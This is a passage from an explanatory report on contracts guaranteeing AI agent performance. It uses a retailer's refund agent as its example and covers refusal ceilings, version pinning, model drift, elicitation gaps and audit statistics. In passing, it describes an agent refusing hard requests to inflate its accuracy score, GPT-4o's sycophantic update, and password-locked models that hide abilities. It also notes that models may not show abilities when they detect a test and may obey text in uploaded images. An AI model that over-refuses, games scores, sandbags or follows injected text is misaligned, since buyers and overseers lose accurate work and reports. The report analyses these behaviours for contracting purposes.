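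Customers have fewer rights when a developer changes a service without withdrawing it. If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI promises to notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave, on thirty days' written notice. ConductAtlas quotes the same deadline from the version dated January 2026. But OpenAI decides whether an update has reduced functionality, and the five days begin only if it sends a notice. A fall in refund accuracy from 96% to 91% might not qualify, because the service still performs all the same functions, though less well. Leaving may also be expensive. Under the 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately unless the customer terminates "for cause", and it is unclear from the agreement whether leaving after a harmful update counts.

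### A model contract written for buyers

The model contract by Bridge and colleagues shows what a buyer would ask for if it could choose the terms. The nine authors, most of them from large companies that buy technology, wrote it for the Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade body. It lists its performance promises under the heading "Possible Future Issues", which suggests that the authors did not yet consider them standard.

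The seller first promises that outputs will be "materially accurate", in line with both the documentation and a set of numerical targets. A separate clause requires the seller to "meet or exceed" each target. If the refund agent scores 94.8% against a target of 95%, the seller has breached the second clause but could argue that the agent was still materially accurate. The retailer should rely on the numerical targets and treat the general promise as a fallback for tasks that have no target.

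The contract also sets a ceiling on hallucinations, which it defines as the percentage of outputs that contain inaccurate, fabricated or unsupported claims. Under this definition, a single bad claim makes the whole output count as a hallucination, so longer outputs are more likely to fail. If each claim the agent makes has a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, about 4.9% of outputs with five claims would contain an error, and 18.2% of those with twenty. A seller could therefore meet the ceiling by making the agent write less. Shorter outputs might suit the retailer, but the parties should choose them deliberately and specify the kind of output to be measured.

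Another ceiling limits how often the system may refuse permitted tasks. It is mainly meant to stop a seller from tightening its content filters until the product becomes useless, but it also protects the accuracy figure. When messy requests rise to 10% of the month's total, the refund agent's accuracy falls to 94.2% and the seller is in breach. If the agent declines every messy request, it scores 98% on the rest and appears to meet the target, but the retailer's staff must decide 1,000 cases by hand. Those refusals would exceed a 3% ceiling. A very low ceiling, however, could push the agent to guess in cases it should pass to a person, so the retailer might do better to count sensible referrals separately.

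The next clause forbids changes that cause "a material degradation in any service level or Accuracy Target". If the seller plans a change reasonably likely to have that effect, it must give notice, and the buyer may stay on the old version or end the affected part of the contract without penalty. This is much stronger than OpenAI's exit right, because the buyer can refuse the change and keep the service.

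The clause has two problems. The seller may be unable to predict how an update will affect refund decisions unless it has the retailer's test cases. And an update can cause trouble without lowering any average. Suppose a new version corrects 200 of the old version's monthly errors and makes 200 new ones. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the retailer's clerks have learned to check for the old mistakes and will miss many of the new ones. To catch this, the parties would have to run both versions on the same requests and count the decisions that went from right to wrong.

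The right to version pinning lasts twelve months from the version's general release, not from the date of the contract. A retailer that signs ten months after release therefore has only two months of guaranteed stability left, plus up to 90 days' notice before the seller withdraws the version. The authors suggest negotiating a period of six to twenty-four months, depending on how much checking the use requires. A buyer could also ask for the period to start when the system passes its acceptance test.

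The definitions limit what the seller must keep fixed. Pinning applies to the "AI Model", which includes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the "inference logic" (the program that runs them). A separate term, "AI Services", covers the user interface and the components that process requests before they reach the model and answers after they leave it. A new filter that blocks customers' complaints about defective knives might therefore comply with the pinning clause, and the retailer would have to rely on the refusal ceiling or the ban on degradation.

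The remedies are stronger for downtime than for inaccuracy. If the refund agent is offline for 90 minutes in a month, the retailer receives a $500 credit. But the retailer gains the right to leave over accuracy only after two missed targets in a row, so a seller that misses every other month never triggers it. A better trigger might be any two misses in six months.

Almost all of this depends on Schedule A-1, the test schedule, which is only a placeholder. The accuracy, hallucination and refusal figures all refer to it, as does the clause on resolving performance disputes. A buyer who signed the contract with that schedule blank would have a remedy for missed accuracy but no agreed way to prove a miss. The buyer would then have to rely on the general promise of material accuracy, which a seller could dispute case by case.

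Examples for common tasks may yet be published, but the empty page shows which parts of an AI guarantee lawyers can standardise. A clause on notice or refunds works about as well for a hospital as for a shop, but the hospital and the shop each need their own test cases, and lawyers can't write those alone. For the shop, someone who knows the refund policy has to decide the right answer when a customer returns half of a gift set.

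### What buyers obtain in negotiation

Large buyers can get better terms than the published ones. Morgan Lewis describes deals in which sellers accept performance benchmarks and a duty to fix the system when its outputs fall short, at least where the AI performs critical tasks. The firm says accuracy thresholds take a lot of time to create. It doesn't say how many such deals exist, and its clients are unlikely to be typical, so a small retailer may not be able to get the same terms.

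*Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, distinguishes commitments about implementation, operation, the agent's performance and the business outcome. For the refund agent, these might be a launch date, a maximum response time, the share of requests it completes without human help, and a reduction in customers' average wait for a refund. Mayer Brown advises buyers that a working agent may still bring no benefit if the process around it doesn't change. For example, a faster agent won't help much if every refund still waits three days for a manager's signature.

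But the seller controls less of the result at each step from launch date to business outcome. Mayer Brown's analysis concerns integrators, companies that assemble agents from other companies' models and tools. An integrator will reasonably object that its results depend on the buyer's data, staff and decisions, and on model providers it can't direct. The firm recommends listing these dependencies in the contract. An integrator that wants to be excused should have to report the failed dependency promptly, keep working on everything else and show that the failure caused it to miss the target. Without those conditions, a seller could blame almost any month of poor results on the retailer's records.

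Bridge and colleagues expect sellers to object to accuracy targets on the grounds that AI accuracy is probabilistic, that the parties may disagree about measurement, and that the buyer controls the inputs. They answer that a target can be statistical, and that the contract can specify the measurement method and limit the target to designated tasks. These are good answers to the objections as stated, but they don't address the seller's exposure to its own supplier, which may be the most serious obstacle. Under Mayer Brown's principle that responsibility should follow control, an integrator that chose the model would bear more of the risk than one whose customer insisted on it. That seems fair between integrator and customer, but it leaves very little responsibility with the company that trained the model and probably knows most about it.

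Lawyers also question the usual remedy, service credits. At roundtables that the law firm Loeb held in New York in February 2026, participants thought credits were often insufficient for inaccurate output and suggested requiring the seller to retrain the model. That could work well for a seller that trains its own small model. The refund agent's seller can't retrain Claude, but it could change the agent's instructions or add a rule that checks dates. Retraining can also alter behaviour that nobody complained about, so a contract that requires it should require repeating the full acceptance test afterwards.

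### Which system did the seller promise?

When a model changes, the parties may disagree about whether the retailer still has the system it bought. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, rejects the view that an artifact stays the same only if its physical make-up does, because he finds it too strict to be useful. He instead treats two AI systems as the same system of a given kind if they perform the same function, are judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness and maintain compatible levels of it. By this test, a refund agent could remain the same system after a complete change of model if it kept deciding refunds about as reliably.

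A contract can tie its performance promise to particular weights, through a pinning clause, or to the job, through a service level that applies whatever model does the work. A service level is usually better for the retailer, because under a pinning clause the seller might argue that its 95% promise concerned a model that no longer exists. But the contract's description of the job may leave out things the retailer values. If it covers only accuracy, a new model that is just as accurate but much ruder to customers would count as the same system.

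Ferrario also observes that under any criterion of identity, if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. A contract that compares each update only with the previous version can violate this rule. Suppose the agent starts at 98%, and the parties agree that a loss of half a point is immaterial. After eight such losses the agent is at 94%, although no single update was a material degradation. The parties can avoid this by comparing every version with the one that passed the acceptance test, or with a fixed minimum.

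*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that models change while in use. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The March version was right 97.6% of the time when asked whether numbers were prime, and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

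Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The June version's programs failed largely because it wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the test did not remove. In a later version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers and reported a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

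The criticism is right about capability, but that would be little help to a buyer. If the retailer's software needs plain code and receives formatting marks, it stops working, however capable the model is. A performance guarantee covers what the customer receives, so a change in behaviour can breach it even if the model has lost no ability. The difference between changed behaviour and lost ability matters more for the remedy. The seller could restore the old results in an afternoon by removing the formatting marks or changing the instructions, while a real loss of ability might force it to go back to the earlier model.

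On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Three days later it began to restore the previous version. The company later explained that its automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release covered sycophancy. The misread dates also got through testing because nobody had included a case that would have revealed them. A sycophantic refund agent might approve too many claims from confident customers, and the retailer would notice only if it tracked wrongful approvals separately.

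Anthropic's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on pinning a model version, because the models hadn't changed. In September 2025 the company reported that three infrastructure faults had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

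The first fault would have been hard to detect from a monthly average. Suppose the refund agent normally gets 96% of requests right, but only 80% of those sent to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, accuracy falls by about an eighth of a percentage point, far less than the ordinary variation between months. In an hour with 16% affected, it falls to 93.4%. The fault also affected users unevenly, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One retailer could have had very poor results for a week while the developer's overall figures looked normal. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to measure their own results rather than rely on the seller's.

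In 2026, customers also had trouble with settings and tools around the models. Anthropic removed the controls for randomness, such as "temperature", from the 21 October version of its programming interface. Some of its newer models already rejected unusual values. A retailer that had set the temperature to zero, to make similar claims more likely to get the same decision, would have to give up that setting or stay on an older interface and an older model. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 30 November for its model evaluation tools and recommended that customers move to another product. A buyer whose acceptance test ran on those tools had to rebuild the test, and would be sensible to keep the cases and the scoring program on its own computers.

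Consumers have had to rely on complaints more than contracts to keep access to a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users objected that they needed more time. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later (OpenAI, 2026). Companies that used GPT-4o through the programming interface received notice in October and kept the model for longer.

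### What pinning costs

Version pinning protects the retailer from such surprises, but it also preserves the agent's existing faults. A pinned agent that misreads 03/11 as 11 March will keep doing so, though the seller may be able to correct this with a new instruction, without changing the model. Other faults, such as a tendency to obey text in an uploaded image, may be hard to remove without a new model, and customers who discover them can exploit them until the pinning period ends.

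Waiting also has a cost that the retailer can estimate. Suppose the pinned agent decides 95.6% of the 10,000 monthly requests correctly and a new version would decide 97% correctly. Staying on the old version means 140 extra errors a month, which cost $11,200 at $80 each. Suppose also that the new version has a 10% chance of containing an unknown fault that would cost $200,000 before anyone caught it. Switching without a test then has an expected loss of $20,000, so waiting a month for a proper test is worth it. After two months, waiting has cost $22,400, more than the expected loss the retailer was avoiding. A right to stay on an old version is therefore most valuable to a buyer that uses the time to test the next one.

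OpenAI advises customers to do roughly that before they switch, by running representative requests through both models and comparing the outputs, speed and cost. The retailer could have the new version decide a few thousand real requests without acting on its decisions, and have clerks review only the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 4% of 3,000 requests, the clerks would have 120 cases to review, perhaps two days' work. This would reveal most of the harm an update might do to refund decisions, but it would miss mistakes that both versions make.

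Sellers have their own objection to long pinning periods, which require them to keep computers available for each old model. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. A buyer may be able to pay for an exception. OpenAI says some customers can arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but it directs them to its sales team for the terms. Staying on an old model longer also makes the eventual change larger. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4.1 is a GPT-6 model, so a company that skipped the versions in between has 92 days to adapt to all their differences at once.

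A contract can reduce these costs by treating repairs and upgrades differently. The retailer might let the seller fix a documented security flaw within days if the agent passes the original acceptance test again. It could keep the right to refuse any other change until it has tested the new version. A retailer that accepts a new model should also make sure it can return to the old one for at least the first month. OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update within days because it still had the earlier version.

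## Abilities discovered after release

Version pinning keeps a model's weights fixed, but people can still discover abilities in it, as the retailer's engineer did when the refund agent matched photographs of the same broken lamp. Researchers call the work of drawing out such abilities elicitation. The methods run from carefully written prompts to external tools, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

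### A maximum that nobody observes

Let *e* be one way of using a model, including the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training. Let *c*(*e*) be the model's score on a task when someone uses it that way. The model's capability *C* is the highest score that any method would produce:

*C* = max *c*(*e*), over all possible methods *e*

Testers try only some of these methods. If *L* is the highest score they find, *L* can't exceed *C*, and the elicitation gap is the difference:

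gap = *C* − *L* ≥ 0

Suppose the retailer shows the agent pairs of photographs and asks whether both show the same object. The agent gets 62% right when simply asked, 74% when told to compare the cracks, and 88% when given a tool that enlarges images, so *L* is 88%. If someone gets the agent to 96% next year, the retailer will learn that the gap had been at least eight points, but not how much of it remains.

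When the research group Epoch AI compares models, it takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort and the company hosting the model. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes a model's abilities geometrically, with an inner region of demonstrated ability that elicitation enlarges and an outer boundary around whatever the model might do. Successful trials can only expand the inner region, so drawing the outer boundary requires assuming something about the model that the trials haven't established.

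Even the lower bound depends on accurate scores. Suppose a tester tries twenty prompts, each on 100 fresh cases, and every prompt would score 70% in the long run. The best score will probably be about 78%, by luck alone. A buyer should therefore ask the seller to run the winning prompt again on new cases, and should rely on the second score.

A contract that uses the word "capability" should also limit which methods count, for example to those that cost less than $10,000 to develop and less than $1 per request to run. With unlimited extra training, almost any model could learn almost any task, so its "capability" would reveal little about the product the retailer bought.

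### "At least" and "at most"

A seller can prove that its agent can match photographs correctly at least 85% of the time by demonstrating it to the retailer on enough pairs. Later discoveries about the same model cannot make that claim false. But the guarantee is of little use to the retailer. If the retailer's staff reach only 60%, the seller can blame their prompt, and the retailer would have to show that no prompt reaches 85%.

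The retailer can avoid this by asking for a score under one specified configuration, *e*\*, which is the agent as delivered, with its instructions, tools and spending limit. The promise *c*(*e*\*) ≥ 95% contains no maximum, and either side can test it.

Promising that the agent *cannot* do something is much harder. Suppose the retailer worries about discrimination claims and wants a promise that the agent can't guess customers' nationalities from their messages. The seller tries forty prompts and none does better than chance, so the seller signs. Eight months later a researcher puts twenty labelled messages into the prompt, and the model guesses correctly 70% of the time. The promise was false from the start, although every test had supported it. The seller could never have proved compliance by listing prompts that failed, because one untried prompt that works is enough for the retailer to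 prove a breach.

Failed attempts to find an ability are evidence that the model lacks it, and forty varied attempts by specialists are stronger evidence than two by an intern. But to turn those failures into a probability, the seller has to judge how the methods it tried compare with those it didn't. Nobody can draw prompts at random from everything people might think of, the way the retailer can draw refund requests from last month's files. A model that detects a test may also not show an ability it has.

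Even a genuine ability can be unreliable. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. This test sensibly rules out a single lucky success, but a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still pass it 81% of the time. A retailer that needs 95% of its refunds decided correctly could not use such a model.

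The same experiments let models submit answers repeatedly. In one version, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. With this feedback, repeated submissions raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by 25.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points without it. A refund agent does not get this feedback, and it may already have paid the customer by its third attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the version without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On medical questions, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

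### How much earlier tests missed

Researchers had evidence of large elicitation gaps before today's agents existed. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving models after their initial training. They estimated how many times more training computation an unimproved model would have needed to score as well. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the tools improved performance on those benchmarks as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Toolformer's extra training used about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

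Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as using more than five times the training computation would, and the extra training typically cost under 1% of the original. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest techniques, at under 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000. Many firms besides the developer could pay that. However, Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and warn against relying on any single estimate. Their sources were mostly papers announcing that a technique worked, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is.

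In ordinary tests nobody knows *C*, so nobody can check how close elicitation came to it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) solved this by hiding abilities on purpose, in models trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The experimenters then measured how much of the hidden performance various kinds of fine-tuning could recover without the password. On tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, that took a few hundred examples. But when the demonstrations were often wrong, or the locked model couldn't imitate them well, recovery stayed incomplete no matter how many demonstrations the experimenters used.

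This is mildly encouraging for a seller who wants to promise an upper limit on a model's abilities. If fine-tuning on excellent examples fails to produce an ability, the model may well lack it. But excellent examples are hard to supply for tasks that people do badly. Hiding an ability behind a password is also artificial, so abilities that testers overlook in commercial models may respond differently to fine-tuning.

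Recent work has focused on a simpler reason for low scores, which is that testers stop too early. They usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model can read and write, to control costs. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at every task.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
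|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The margins of error on the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains themselves, and the mathematics set had only twelve problems. Budgets also matter for software, even though the gains there were small. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Public tests of software work already use fairly large budgets, so their results include most of that improvement.

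Token budgets matter most on long tasks. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a fixed rate. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. A test limited to 2.5 million tokens would have missed most of what those models could do.

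Other changes make surprisingly little difference. Companies put a lot of work into the scaffold, the program that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared those two commercial scaffolds with METR's own simpler ones. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples with the model Opus 4.5, which is about even, and Codex in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling the budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. But METR's tasks involve no human user, while the commercial products are built for people who check in often, so buyers might see different results on their own work.

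### Abilities that outsiders found

Some of the best public examples come from testers who spent more money per task. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, and a tester who stopped at $10, about 4% of what this run cost, would have recorded a failure.

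The rebuilt version of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case involving dates. The model had probably seen gotree's public code in training, which may have helped. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models had rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild others that did.

Security testing has produced a similar discovery. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much larger token budgets, on models released up to November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60, so a customer or a criminal could easily pay for one.

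A third case needed only a change of procedure. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. With the same model and effort setting, the agent scored higher when it was asked to stop and report a difficulty and then allowed to continue. It also used more tokens in every comparison, so the extra computation may explain much of the gain.

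None of these cases proves that the developer was unaware of the ability before release. Anthropic, for example, may have known that Opus 4.7 could rebuild large programs. Whether the developer knew would matter under the American Law Institute's warranty against known defects, but not under an express promise.

### Two meanings of capability overhang

People use "capability overhang" to mean either abilities nobody has found or known abilities that few people use. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* is about abilities that better elicitation might still reveal. Below it, one commenter doubted that better commercial scaffolds would raise scores on a standard coding benchmark by more than a new generation of models had.

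OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase to mean the difference between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. To the analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI's similar talk of a "capability gap" sounded like a way to avoid admitting that the company lacked a product people clearly wanted.

A contract has to treat an undiscovered ability differently from one that is known but unused. Before the engineer connected the old claims, photograph matching was undiscovered, so neither side could have priced it or written a test for it. A month later, both sides know about the ability, although the retailer doesn't yet use it. They can now agree on a set of photographs, a pass mark and an extra fee. If the retailer does nothing, it may lose money to fraud, but a lawyer could fill any gap in the guarantee.

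### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued for years about whether larger models gain abilities abruptly. On some tasks, scores stay close to zero as models grow, then rise sharply at a certain size. If abilities do appear this way, developers can learn little about the next model by testing today's. Critics reply that all-or-nothing scoring can create the jump, and that the underlying skill may be improving gradually.

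The refund agent shows how this could happen. Suppose a correct decision takes five independent steps, such as reading the receipt, finding the date and applying the policy, and a mistake in any step makes the decision wrong. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, the agent decides 3% of cases correctly. At 70% per step it gets 17% right, at 90% it gets 59%, and at 99% it gets 95%. Someone who tracked only whole decisions would see the agent go from useless to good rather quickly, but could have forecast this by tracking the steps, which improved steadily.

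The critics' argument explains the measurements well, but the retailer pays for whole decisions, so the jump from 17% to 59% is a real change for it. The argument also helps a forecaster only if someone has identified the steps in advance, and nobody was recording how well models compared cracks in lamps.

Researchers have not settled which scale to use. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady progress could look like a leap across the 2-to-30-minute range. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026),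 in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, still describe AI capabilities as emerging "unpredictably", so whether such leaps can be predicted also remains unsettled.

Smooth average scores can also hide irregular results on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. This is another reason for the retailer to repeat its acceptance test after an upgrade.

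This dispute matters less for a retailer with a pinned model, because it is mostly about what happens as developers build larger models, and a pinned model stays the same size. Its newly found abilities come from new prompts, tools and budgets.

### Could a seller warrant a ceiling?

A seller might promise an upper limit if someone could forecast how far elicitation will go, but recent forecasts of new models have a poor record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks of about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this prediction looked much too low. The estimate for one new model was already about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about five hours for its predecessor.

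AISI had similar trouble with cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and that two newer models then beat even the faster trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the task times for humans could shift any one model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A seller who guarantees a ceiling for one model has to rely on that model's horizon, which is less reliable than the doubling time.

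The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models would succeed so often on its narrow security tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models do have clear weaknesses. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such results are weak grounds for a seller to guarantee a ceiling, because they only record failed attempts, as the forty prompts about nationality did.

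Plateaus are the best evidence for a ceiling on performance. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. In the AISI experiments, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. Perhaps a seller could keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, add a margin and promise the resulting figure.

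An AI system's scores can plateau under one method and keep rising under another. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers expected results on a set of machine-learning tasks to plateau quickly. A single long attempt typically did, but when they ran many shorter attempts and kept the best, the scores continued to rise. METR doesn't yet know where such gains end, and AISI lists as an open question whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones.

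Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one known to be dangerous. In a contract, a seller whose model scores 54% on guessing nationality might promise a score of no more than 65%. Nobody has a good method for choosing that eleven-point margin. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to predict such gains, concluded that the available data were insufficient.

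A seller might more plausibly promise that nobody could do a task reliably for less than a stated cost, but token prices fall, and a better prompt could suddenly make the cost calculation worthless. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and illustrated this with a model that rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If that trend continued, reaching 95% would take about twelve more doublings, or over 200 billion tokens. At roughly $10 for 50 million tokens, one attempt would cost more than $40,000, which the seller might state as the minimum.

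A seller could also charge for the uncertainty. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance each year that someone will break the ceiling, in which case it would owe the retailer the full $60,000 cap. The expected cost is $3,000 a year, or $250 a month on top of the $5,000 fee. That might be acceptable with one customer. With 200 customers on the same model, a single published prompt would break every promise at once, and the seller would owe $12 million. Refund errors at different shops partly average out over a year, but these losses would all fall in the same year.

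A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Developers already use safety cases to make claims about what their models can't do. Lee and colleagues discuss an existing template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. The argument links this claim to test results and expert reasoning, and developers revise it as they learn more. A regulator can find a safety case persuasive and still ask for more evidence next year. Under a warranty, however, the seller owes damages if the claim turns out to be false, no matter how reasonable the argument was.

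The seller can still give a warranty about its search. It could state that four specialists spent 200 hours and $20,000 trying to make the model guess nationalities, with permission to fine-tune it, and never got above 54%. A later discovery wouldn't make that statement false. The seller could also promise to tell the retailer within ten days if it learns of a method that does better. The retailer could then change what the agent sees before customers complain, for example by replacing their free-text messages with a form.

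## How much testing a promised failure rate needs

A seller that can't safely promise what its model is unable to do can still promise how often the model will fail at a stated job, because the parties can estimate a failure rate by sampling. The number of cases they need depends mostly on how rare the failure is supposed to be. A few hundred cases can support a promise of 99% success, but a promise of one failure in a million needs about three million cases, which is more than any retailer will pay to have labeled.

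### Clean tests and the rule of three

Suppose the refund contract contains a second promise, that the agent will pay a customer more than the purchase price in at most 1% of decisions. The seller tests *n* requests and finds no overpayment. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

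(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 300 cases and no failures, the bound is 1%.

The 95% means that if the agent's true rate were above the bound, at least 95% of such tests would turn up an overpayment. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's rate is within the bound. That chance would also depend on what the parties knew about the agent beforehand.

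| Highest failure rate promised | Clean cases needed | Work for one clerk at 60 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 day |
| 1% | 299 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 200 working years |

A test that allows no failures will often reject an agent that meets the promised rate. An agent that overpays in 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing a 299-case test. At 0.1%, its chance is 74%. The parties could instead agree on a longer test that allows one failure, which takes 473 cases to support the same 1% limit. They should choose the plan before running the first case, since a seller who can extend a failed test at will is going to pass more often than it should.

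Rarer failures are more likely to escape testing, which benefits the seller. If the agent overpays once in 10,000 decisions, a 1,000-case acceptance test will miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). Once the agent is deciding 10,000 requests a month, the same fault will appear at least once in about 63% of months. The retailer could easily accept the agent in May after a properly run test and find an overpayment in June.

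### Monthly audits and their margin

The main refund promise allows failures, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose an independent reviewer labels 500 randomly chosen decisions each month, and the agent passes if at least 475 are correct. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, which gives these exact chances:

| True accuracy | Chance of failing the month's audit |
|---|---|
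| 97% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 10.8% |
| 95% | 44.7% |
| 94% | 80.0% |

A 96% agent meets the promised rate but still fails the monthly audit about one month in ten, while a 94% agent falls short of it but passes one month in five. If the contract pays a credit for every failed audit, the seller of the 96% agent has a 75% chance of owing at least one credit in a year. The retailer with the 94% agent receives no credit in two or three months of the year.

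The template contract that lets the buyer exit after two consecutive misses distinguishes the two agents better than it first seemed to. The 96% agent has an 11% chance of triggering the exit in a year, while the 94% agent has a 90% chance of doing so within four months. The looser trigger, any two misses in six months, raises the 96% agent's six-month risk from 5% to 13%.

The parties can set a margin by calculating how much the result could vary by chance. An agent that is exactly 95% accurate makes 25 errors in 500 on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.9. It has about a 5% chance of landing more than 1.645 standard deviations, or about eight errors, above that average, and about the same chance of landing that far below it. By the exact binomial figures, 16 errors or fewer is good evidence that the agent is more than 95% accurate, 34 or more is good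 evidence of a breach, and anything from 17 to 33 is inconclusive.

Someone has to bear the risk in the middle band, from 17 to 33 errors, and the choice of who bears it is not a statistical one. A retailer could accept the agent only if it makes 16 errors or fewer, but an agent that is 96% accurate would pass that test only 22% of the time. A seller could agree to pay credits only at 34 errors or more, but it would then owe a credit for a 94% accurate agent in only one month out of four. A sensible compromise is to label more cases whenever the result is inconclusive.

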